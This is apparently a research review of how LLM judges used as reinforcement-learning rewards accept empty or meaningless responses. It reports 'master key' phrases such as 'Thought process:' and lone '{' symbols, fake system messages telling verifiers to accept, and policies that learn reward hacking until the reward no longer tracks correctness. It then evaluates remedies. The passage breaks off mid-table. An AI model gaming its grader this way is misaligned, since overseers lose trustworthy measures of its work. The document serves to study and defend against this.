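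A flawed judge doesn't always cause a collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, describes another study in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs.

Judges had already rewarded irrelevant responses on benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), one fixed response, unrelated to any of the questions, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers designed that response to cheat, whereas the phrases in the collapsed run emerged from ordinary training with a judge whose prompt included the correct answer.

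### Ten empty responses, five sets of questions

Zhao and colleagues call a response of this kind a master key, because the same one gets a YES on many different questions. They tested ten:

- four symbols: a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon;
- three English openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution";
- the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words that they give for "Solution": 解, かいせつ and Respuesta.

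Each key served as the response to 18,252 questions from five benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic problems, MATH has high-school problems, and AIME has olympiad-level mathematics problems. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover many other fields, and their reference answers are often long pieces of text.

The judge's prompt always included the reference answer, and general-purpose judges received the template shown earlier, with its instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The researchers needed no human labels because a colon doesn't answer any of the questions, so every YES is a false positive. The table gives the FPR in percent, averaged over the ten keys. The last column gives the highest rate for any one key on any one benchmark.

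| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
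| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The rates behind these means vary widely between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on AIME, where it accepted master keys 28.2% of the time, while o1 almost never accepted one there. A developer who trains a model on olympiad problems would learn little from either judge's overall mean.

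For training, the highest rate (last column) matters more than the mean, because a policy can exploit a judge with a single phrase. GPT-4o's highest rate came from "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from a blank space on MATH. General-Verifier, a judge fine-tuned to check answers, had a mean of only 9.7% but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems.

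The exact wording of a response that contains no answer strongly affects how often a judge accepts it. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of problems, the Chinese translation on 25.0%, the Spanish on 1.9% and the Japanese on 0.5%. These words mean roughly the same thing, so something besides meaning must affect the verdict. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges treat some of these words as harmless because they are common in question-and-answer datasets.

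The researchers also showed that new master keys are easy to find. They used an embedding model to search about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for text similar in meaning to the three English openers, then picked six of the closest matches. GPT-4o accepted these on an average of 18% of questions, compared with 28% for the three originals. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K questions. A developer who blocks a fixed list of phrases will therefore miss many others that work.

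### Why a high kappa doesn't rule this out

Qwen2.5-72B accepted about two-thirds of the master keys, yet its kappa with human graders was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B could agree closely with human graders and still accept most master keys because the two results come from different kinds of response.

To measure kappa, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer 100 questions from each benchmark. Five of the authors graded the 500 responses, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The responses were ordinary answers and included no master keys, so the kappa does not measure how the judge treats responses that contain no answer.

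Adding a few empty responses would barely have changed the judge's kappa. Suppose 250 of the 500 responses are correct, and the judge wrongly rejects 15 of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 15 of the incorrect ones, which gives a kappa of 0.88. The table adds empty responses to this sample.

| Empty responses added | Accepted by the judge | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94% | 0.88 |
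| 5 | 3 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 33 | 89% | 0.77 |

Even with 50 empty responses, the kappa counts as "substantial" on the 1977 scale. But at the end of the collapsed run, almost every response was empty and the judge accepted 90% of them, so its agreement with the gold label was about 10% and its kappa was zero.

A judge's ordinary accuracy is also a poor predictor of whether it will resist master keys. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people almost equally (kappa 0.81 and 0.80), but their mean FPRs were 80.6% and 12.6%. On VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based judges with human labels, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% and GPT-4o 94.2%. GPT-4o led by six points on the harder version, but a developer would not expect from these scores that one of the two judges accepts master keys more than four times as often as the other.

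### Does the judge solve the question itself?

Larger models don't consistently resist master keys better. Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The 0.5B model had the lowest false positive rate. The rate was much higher at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B.

They propose a different explanation for each range of sizes:

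- The 0.5B model compares text literally and rejects anything that looks different from the reference answer.
- The 1.5B and 3B models detect loose similarities of meaning but can't check them carefully.
- The 7B and 14B models can compare the two answers precisely.
- The 32B and 72B models tend to solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution and ignore the response.

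The explanations for the smaller models are weak. The 0.5B model had a kappa of only 0.10 with people, so its low false positive rate may just mean that it rejects most responses. Loose similarity of meaning doesn't easily explain why a 1.5B model would accept a blank space as equivalent to a number. The 7B model's kappa with people (0.80) was no higher than the 1.5B model's (0.83), so there is little reason to think it resists master keys because it compares answers more precisely.

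The explanation for the largest models has more support. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solve the question itself, although it was instructed to compare the response with the reference answer. A judge that does this checks the reference answer instead of the response. It will find that its own answer matches the reference and output YES, even if the response is only a colon.

If the judge makes this mistake only when the question is in the prompt, removing the question should prevent it. The researchers repeated the test with only the response and the reference answer in the prompt. The table shows the mean FPR with and without the question.

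| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |

The results for mathematics fit the explanation well. On NaturalReasoning, however, Qwen2.5-72B accepted half of the empty responses even though it had no question to solve. This may be partly because the reference answers there are long written texts, which are easier than a bare number to mistake for the solution the judge is supposed to grade.

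Another experiment provides stronger evidence, although Zhao and colleagues present it only as a test of remedies. They asked four judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. Each cell shows the mean FPR in percent with the ordinary prompt, then with reasoning and voting. Some of the Llama averages are calculated from the published results for each key.

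| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 | 51.4 → 5.3 | 62.3 → 34.5 | 66.8 → 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 80.6 → 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 | 55.0 → 30.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

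When they reasoned first, all four judges accepted the most master keys on GSM8K, fewer on MATH and the fewest on AIME. We would expect this order if the judges solve the problem as they reason. A judge would reach the reference answer itself on an easy problem and output YES, but on an olympiad problem it would often get a different answer, or none, and output NO.

The same idea could explain why Qwen2.5-7B became so much worse. The ordinary prompt limits it to a single word, so it can't work through the arithmetic. When it can write out its reasoning, it can solve most GSM8K problems, and its false positive rate on that benchmark rises from 12.8% to 87.6%. A 72B model may be able to reach some of these answers without writing anything down, which would make it more vulnerable than the 7B model under the ordinary prompt.

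But this can't be the whole explanation. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3-8B accepted 82.0% of master keys on AIME, though a model of that size can solve few of those problems. Claude 4 Sonnet also accepted a higher share on AIME than on GSM8K, which is far easier.

A judge might instead accept an empty response because the reference answer looks plausible for the question. Judging plausibility takes much less skill than solving the problem, so this could explain the Llama results. Reasoning would then help on hard problems because the judge would try to solve them, and usually fail, instead of relying on a quick impression.

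### Evidence from wrong reference answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, show more directly that judges rely on their own answers. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with others of the same type, such as a goalkeeper's name with another person's. They then asked judges to grade two responses, one that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. They told the judges to grade against the reference in the prompt, even if it was wrong.

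Replacing the reference answers in SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so Qwen2.5-72B must often have graded by its own answer instead of the reference. Accuracy fell most on responses that matched the new reference, which the judges often rejected. It hardly changed when the replacement matched the judge's own answer.

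Larger models were not consistently better in this test either. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 was much more reliable, losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets.

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's own answer can override the reference, but they didn't test empty responses, so their results support only part of the explanation. When the reference is correct, the judge's own answer usually matches it, and a judge that compares those two will output YES without using the response.

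Pairing master keys with wrong reference answers would help separate the possible causes. A judge that solves the question should reject these pairs. A judge that only checks plausibility should accept them when the wrong answer looks reasonable. A judge that mistakes the reference for the response should accept them however absurd the reference is.

### Reasoning, voting and shorter prompts

Reasoning is risky as a general remedy because its effect varies by judge and dataset. In the table of results with reasoning, the mean FPR fell for three of the four judges but more than tripled for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B's mean improved, but it accepted more master keys on GSM8K and MATH. A developer who tested that judge with reasoning only on the multi-subject questions would see its FPR fall from 51.4% to 5.3% and might then use it to train on arithmetic.

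Voting can't correct an error that the judge usually makes. If a judge accepts a response in 30% of independent samples, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time. If the judge accepts it in 70% of samples, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues applied reasoning and voting together, so their results don't separate the two effects.

Judges from different model families share this error too. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B accepted the response "Solution" on 82.2% of problems and Qwen2.5-72B on 90.5%, so both must have accepted it on at least 72.7%. A panel of three that included both judges would accept it by majority vote on at least that share of problems.

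Removing the question works better for mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it there. They advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two written answers are equivalent. For example, "the second one" may be a correct response to a question that lists three options, but a judge can't determine this from the reference answer alone. The researchers didn't measure how well the judges graded ordinary answers without the question, so it's unclear how much removing it would hurt their accuracy, even for mathematics.

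Prompt instructions seem less effective. General-Verifier's prompt tells it not to solve the question, yet it marked a blank space correct on 66.8% of MATH problems. Omni-Judge must write down the student's final answer before giving a verdict, yet it marked the response "Thought process:" correct on 54.1% of the multi-subject questions.

### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning judges on examples of empty responses. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step.

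The researchers kept only the first sentence of each of these new answers and labeled it NO. In a typical one, the solver needs to find the median and the average of some donations, but neither number is given. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten master keys in the test. The researchers trained two judges on the combined 180,000 examples and called them Master-RM (RM stands for reward model).

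The table compares them with the untrained 7B model and with Multi-sub RM, an earlier 7B judge trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

| Judge | Training examples | Mean FPR | Highest FPR | Kappa with people | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
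| Master-RM-32B | 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

The extra examples did not make the judges noticeably worse at ordinary grading. Training on 20,000 additional examples labeled NO could have led a judge to reject correct answers. Some of those labels may also be wrong, since the first sentence of an answer to an easy question sometimes contains the answer.

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came before the extra examples were added. Multi-sub RM, which was trained without them, already had a mean FPR of 1.1%, although its training labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two-thirds of master keys. This is probably because the responses in the original data were ordinary attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B grades accurately. The comparison with the untrained model isn't exact, because the trained judges used a different prompt.

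Adding the openers lowered the mean false positive rate mainly on NaturalReasoning, from 5.2% for Multi-sub RM to 0.7% for Master-RM-7B. On the other four benchmarks, Multi-sub RM's mean was already 0.1% or lower. The reduction is still valuable because Multi-sub RM's remaining errors followed a pattern that a policy could exploit. It accepted "Thought process:" on 10.9% of NaturalReasoning questions, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B.

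Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it, so the experiment doesn't show that it would resist exploitation during training. They note that their training examples don't cover phrases from the end of a solution, where a model claims to have checked its work.

### Judges released in 2026

The problem persists in at least one judge released in 2026. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open models from that year on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems, but almost none of the other 13 patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of the problems.

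"Thought process:", the phrase from the collapsed run, was far less successful with these models than with older ones:

| Judge | "Thought process:" | "{" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (2026) | 3.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 1.5% | 0% |

All three judges used the same prompt, which left out the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers. The 86% for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore a reason not to rely on removing the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the same model accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and on no GSM8K or AIME problems. The two studies used different problems, but differences in prompt wording and verdict format probably account for much of the gap. The judge had no question to solve in either study, so it must sometimes accept empty responses for a reason other than trying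 to solve the question.

Results for two models from one family, with built-in reasoning switched off, can't establish how common the problem is among current judges. There appear to be no comparable published figures for the closed models of 2026. GPT-5's results with wrong reference answers suggest that newer models may follow the reference more closely, but a judge that does so can still mark a response with no answer, such as "{", correct.

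Lyu and colleagues also tested xVerify-0.5B, a small judge trained to choose between the labels "Correct" and "Incorrect", which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. A developer can run a similar check on any judge without human labels, and testing ten empty responses on each of 500 questions takes only 5,000 calls. The check should use the same prompt and settings as the training run, because Qwen2.5-7B's results differed so much between the two studies.

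## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that checks answers?

Training can make a judge much less accurate without altering it, because the policy changes the responses that the judge grades. Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of responses, where mistakes on a rare kind of response barely affect its measured accuracy. During training, that kind of response can become the most common.

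### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a policy answers with a trick, such as a lone bracket, in 1 of 10,000 responses, and the judge accepts the trick 80% of the time but makes no other errors. The judge then judges 99.992% of responses correctly, and a test set of 8,000 responses has a 45% chance of containing no examples of the trick.

A training run gives the policy many more chances to use the trick. With 1,024 prompts per step and eight responses to each, the trick will turn up in more than half of all steps. If the judge accepts a response that uses it and rejects the other seven in the group, that response gets an advantage of 2.47.

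If honest attempts receive an average reward of 0.5, the trick scores higher, so training tends to spread it. Once every response uses the trick, true accuracy is zero and the same judge is right on only 20% of responses, but a developer watching the reward sees it rise from 0.5 to 0.8. GRPO also can't reverse this once all responses to a prompt are identical, because a consistent judge gives them identical rewards. The collapsed run that revealed the master keys ended in much the same state.

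Errors without a pattern do far less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a model in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A right response then earns the true-positive rate (the share of right responses that the judge accepts) on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The strength of the learning signal is the difference:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

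A judge that accepts 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8, the difference between the two rates, so training still favors right responses, but less strongly than with a perfect judge. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. In this simple model, the threshold is J = 0.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the verdicts and measured each run's best unit-test score. The score was 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.869 with 30% of each, even though J fell from 0.9 to 0.4. With 50% of each, where the verdict is unrelated to correctness, the score was 0.781. Nearly all these figures come from single runs, but they suggest that random errors do fairly little harm. The bracket trick violates the model's assumption because the chance of an error then depends on what the response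 contains.

### What rule-based verifiers miss

The obvious protection is to check answers with hand-written rules instead of a judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of doing this in mathematics. The researchers collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of two people with a kappa of 0.93.

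All three rule-based verifiers in the study had a precision above 99%, so more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, was lower. The rules rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference answer was the same quantity written as a binomial coefficient.

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86%, which means verifiers rejected about one correct answer in seven. That figure matches the recall of the simplest of the three verifiers, which mainly compares strings. The other two averaged about 93% on responses from a 32B model, and the training runs used one of them. Recall tended to fall as the model writing the answers became stronger.

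The researchers then built a hybrid verifier, in which rules check every answer first and a model verifier checks only the ones the rules reject. Their first model verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training for grading. On one of the four sets, DeepScaleR, the hybrid raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with a hybrid of rules and a model verifier. Further training with rules alone did not close the gap. The model verifier increased training time by 25.7%.

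The size of the gain is uncertain because the study reports one result for each verifier, and more than a third of the 2.3-point difference comes from AIME24, a benchmark of only 30 problems.

Still, correct answers that the rules reject could plausibly affect training. If the policy writes 45° in all eight responses and the rules accept only π/4, the policy learns nothing from a problem it solved. If it writes 45° in some responses and π/4 in others, training makes it less likely to write 45°, even though that answer is also correct.

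The same rules did worse on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from fields such as physics and finance, where they accepted only 47% of right answers. A model trained on that set with the rules alone scored 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The score was 45.0% when training also used General-Verifier, the fine-tuned judge from the master-key tests.

This is the strongest argument for judges in tasks with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies the same reasoning by having a language model review answers that the rules reject, and calls these reviews "appeals".

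### A verifier that scored better and trained worse

The untuned verifier still missed about half of the right answers that reached it, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it. They had a 32B model answer 1,000 problems eight times each, sampled verdicts from the 1.5B verifier, and kept those that matched GPT-4o's. Training on about 20,000 of these examples produced R1-Distill-Verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

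It was a worse source of reward than the untuned model. The table shows the accuracy of the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each run.

| Training set and test | Before training | Rules only | Rules + General-Verifier | Rules + R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, same benchmarks | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
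| WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best checkpoint was slightly worse than the untrained model. The DeepScaleR figures are from the best checkpoint, and the policy's accuracy collapsed after it, so they understate the damage.

The researchers had the policy answer 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint to see when the reward stopped measuring correctness. They compared the training reward with an oracle reward based on GPT-4o verdicts that were not used in training. On DeepScaleR, the two stayed close for about 450 steps. The training reward then surged, and the oracle reward later fell steeply. The two rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. GPT-4o accepts some empty responses, so the oracle may have missed part of the hacking, but the fall in benchmark accuracy confirms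 that the policy got worse.

Most of the responses that fooled the verifier were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the response was only "{". The verifier's written reasoning filled in the missing number from the reference, describing the response as the set {0.3}, and then treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number.

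Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because the two verifiers' prompts also differed. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question but no instruction to reject nonsensical answers, while the untuned verifier's prompt included the instruction but not the question. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question can sharply reduce acceptance of empty responses. But the question alone does not fully explain the result, since General-Verifier also received it and still improved accuracy on all three sets.

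A larger judge can fail in a similar way. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B policy trained on HotpotQA questions with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reward. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95% near step 400, but only 6.7% of the responses judged correct contained the reference answer. The policy had learned a style with headers, bullet points and bold type that the judge accepted.

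The SimpleQA questions were not part of training, so testing on new questions does not protect against this problem if the policy can also fool the judge that grades the test. Training went normally for three other models and for every other mix of rewards in the same project. The fact that one policy does not exploit a judge is therefore weak evidence that the next one won't.

### Verifiers that output only a verdict

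After these failures, Huang and colleagues tested many verifiers on worthless responses to 471 problems. For each problem, they randomly picked one response from each of 13 types, including symbols, random text, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages ordering the verifier to accept.

They compared generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before a verdict, with discriminative ones, which output the verdict directly. The table gives precision and recall on answers that the rules had rejected. The last two columns show how often the verifier accepted the worthless responses.

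| Verifier | Kind | Precision / recall | Mean over 13 types | Highest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative, untuned | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Generative, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | Generative, fine-tuned | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Discriminative | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
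| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

R1-Distill-Verifier and xVerify-0.5B had the same recall and similar precision, but one accepted nearly a fifth of the worthless responses and the other almost none. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have little reason to expect this difference.

A low average can also hide one response that the judge often accepts. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the single symbols in this test, while Lyu and colleagues found a 69% acceptance rate for "{" alone. The average is lower because the symbols were chosen at random from a set that included several ineffective ones.

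The judge's prompt also affects the results. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most master keys in the earlier tests, but its mean acceptance rate was 1.2% here, with a prompt that left out the question.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of discriminative verifiers. First, a response can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes, as in the example with "{", whereas a discriminative verifier gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Second, training on a two-way choice may teach the verifier to ignore features unrelated to correctness.

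The second reason has better support. General-purpose judges that output a single YES or NO also produce no reasoning that could be steered, yet they accepted many master keys. xVerify differs from them because it was trained as a verifier. But xVerify and the generative verifiers were trained on different data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the output format.

The researchers also used xVerify-3B in a hybrid verifier to train a policy on DeepScaleR. Through 550 steps, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward. The policy's accuracy on AIME24 rose to 21.7%, versus 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained with rules alone. This is the study's most encouraging result for judges, but it comes from one run that continued only about 100 steps past the point where the other verifier failed.

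The untuned 1.5B verifier accepted 23.6% of single symbols and 20.8% of random strings, but the policy trained against it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the verifier. Yet the same starting model, when trained against the fine-tuned verifier, learned a trick that worked, even though that verifier accepted random strings only half as often. A better explanation may be that no single trick earned more reward from the untuned verifier than a genuine attempt at the problem, but the average acceptance rates can't confirm this.

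### A model trained on its own verdicts

Without a reference answer, the judge can misjudge ordinary-looking responses as well as empty ones. Zhou (2026) studied this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* by training a model on its own verdicts.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and judged them without seeing the right answer. Training used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one for the same problem. A second round repeated the process. Zhou switched off the model's built-in reasoning and required a fixed answer format, which kept accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to catch.

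To check the results, Zhou used what the paper calls a hidden-anchor audit:

1. Software compares each final answer with the dataset's answer and records whether they match exactly.
2. The judge never sees this result, and training never uses it.
3. The audit compares the judge's acceptance rate with the true accuracy before and after training.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The results are averages over three runs. If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is:

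gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can accept at most every response. This limit follows from the definitions, although Zhou presents it as a testable prediction. The limit is higher for a policy that is often wrong, which is why such a policy is most at risk. With built-in reasoning switched on and a base accuracy of 84%, the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

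The policy's wrong answers became more persuasive. On a smaller set of 128 problems, the original judge, kept frozen, accepted 65% of them before training and 89% afterwards. The accepted wrong answers also became shorter on average, so padding can't explain the change. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

A control run used the exact check as the reward. The gap moved by less than one point, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. But accuracy rose by only three points, so even perfect verdicts improved the policy little in so short a run. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the judge than it seems. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found no detectable gain in accuracy across 12 combinations of policy and judge.

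Training Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts led to reward hacking in three of five runs, in which its acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no such rise.

#### Do the errors fool other judges?

Zhou tested Qwen3-4B's answers on judges that were not used to train it. The table shows one of the three runs, and its last column is calculated from the published differences between the two acceptance rates.

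| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

The errors transferred to every judge, though less to Llama. Requiring all three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers and rejected over a third of the right ones.

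Training on the panel's unanimous verdicts raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. This fits the earlier concern about errors that a panel's members share.

#### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This lowered the false positive rate on the trained policy's wrong answers to 1.2%. Telling the judge to solve the problem independently, without requiring it to write down an answer first, left the rate at 71.9%.

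Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it. The output format may be part of the reason, because the ordinary judge prompt asks for a score before an explanation. If the prompt that told the judge to solve the problem kept that format, the judge had little opportunity to work through the problem before scoring.

This is consistent with the earlier evidence that judges accept some master keys after solving the question themselves. Those judges may have compared their solution with the reference answer, while Zhou's method compares the judge's solution with the response.

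Having the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer also worked when the judge provided the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy again stayed almost flat. The method requires a judge that can solve the task, and Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems. In a programming test, answering first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge worse.

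The programming test involved no training. The 1.7B judge picked the best of several candidate programs, and unit tests hidden from the judge checked whether they worked. With one candidate, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the gap grew to 59 points, and the chosen programs were hardly any better. Selecting for a judge's approval is therefore enough to concentrate its errors.

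### Limiting the update instead of changing the judge

A developer can also keep the judge and restrict how the policy learns from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to do this on GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which also received small rewards for following the required format.

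Without any restriction, the 0.5B policy's judge score rose sharply while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised its score.

The usual restriction is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the collapsed run also used:

objective = average reward − β × D

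D is the average of ln(p_new / p_start) over the current model's responses, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of a response under the current and starting models. β controls the size of the penalty, which applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Gradient regularization penalizes something else. The gradient, g, describes how the average reward would change if each of the policy's parameters moved slightly. Its length is large where small changes to the policy have a big effect on the reward. The objective becomes:

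objective = average reward − γ × ‖g‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards often form narrow peaks. For example, one arrangement of brackets may earn a high score while a slightly different one earns little. A correct solution, however, keeps its reward when the wording changes. Penalizing large gradients steers training away from narrow peaks but still lets the policy move far from its starting point if the reward changes gradually.

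Calculating the penalty exactly would be expensive, so the method estimates it in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient from a batch of responses and their rewards.
2. Shift the parameters by a tiny amount, ε, in the direction that lowers the reward.
3. Calculate the gradient again at the shifted parameters, using the same responses.
4. Restore the parameters and update them with a combination of the two gradients.

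In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001. With those values, the published code gives the first gradient no weight, apart from a safeguard that limits very large gradients. The update uses the gradient at the slightly worse position, so it favors changes that would still help if the parameters were a little different.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems after training. The 0.5B figures are averages over three runs, and the 1.5B figures come from single runs.

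| Reward and restriction | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restriction | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
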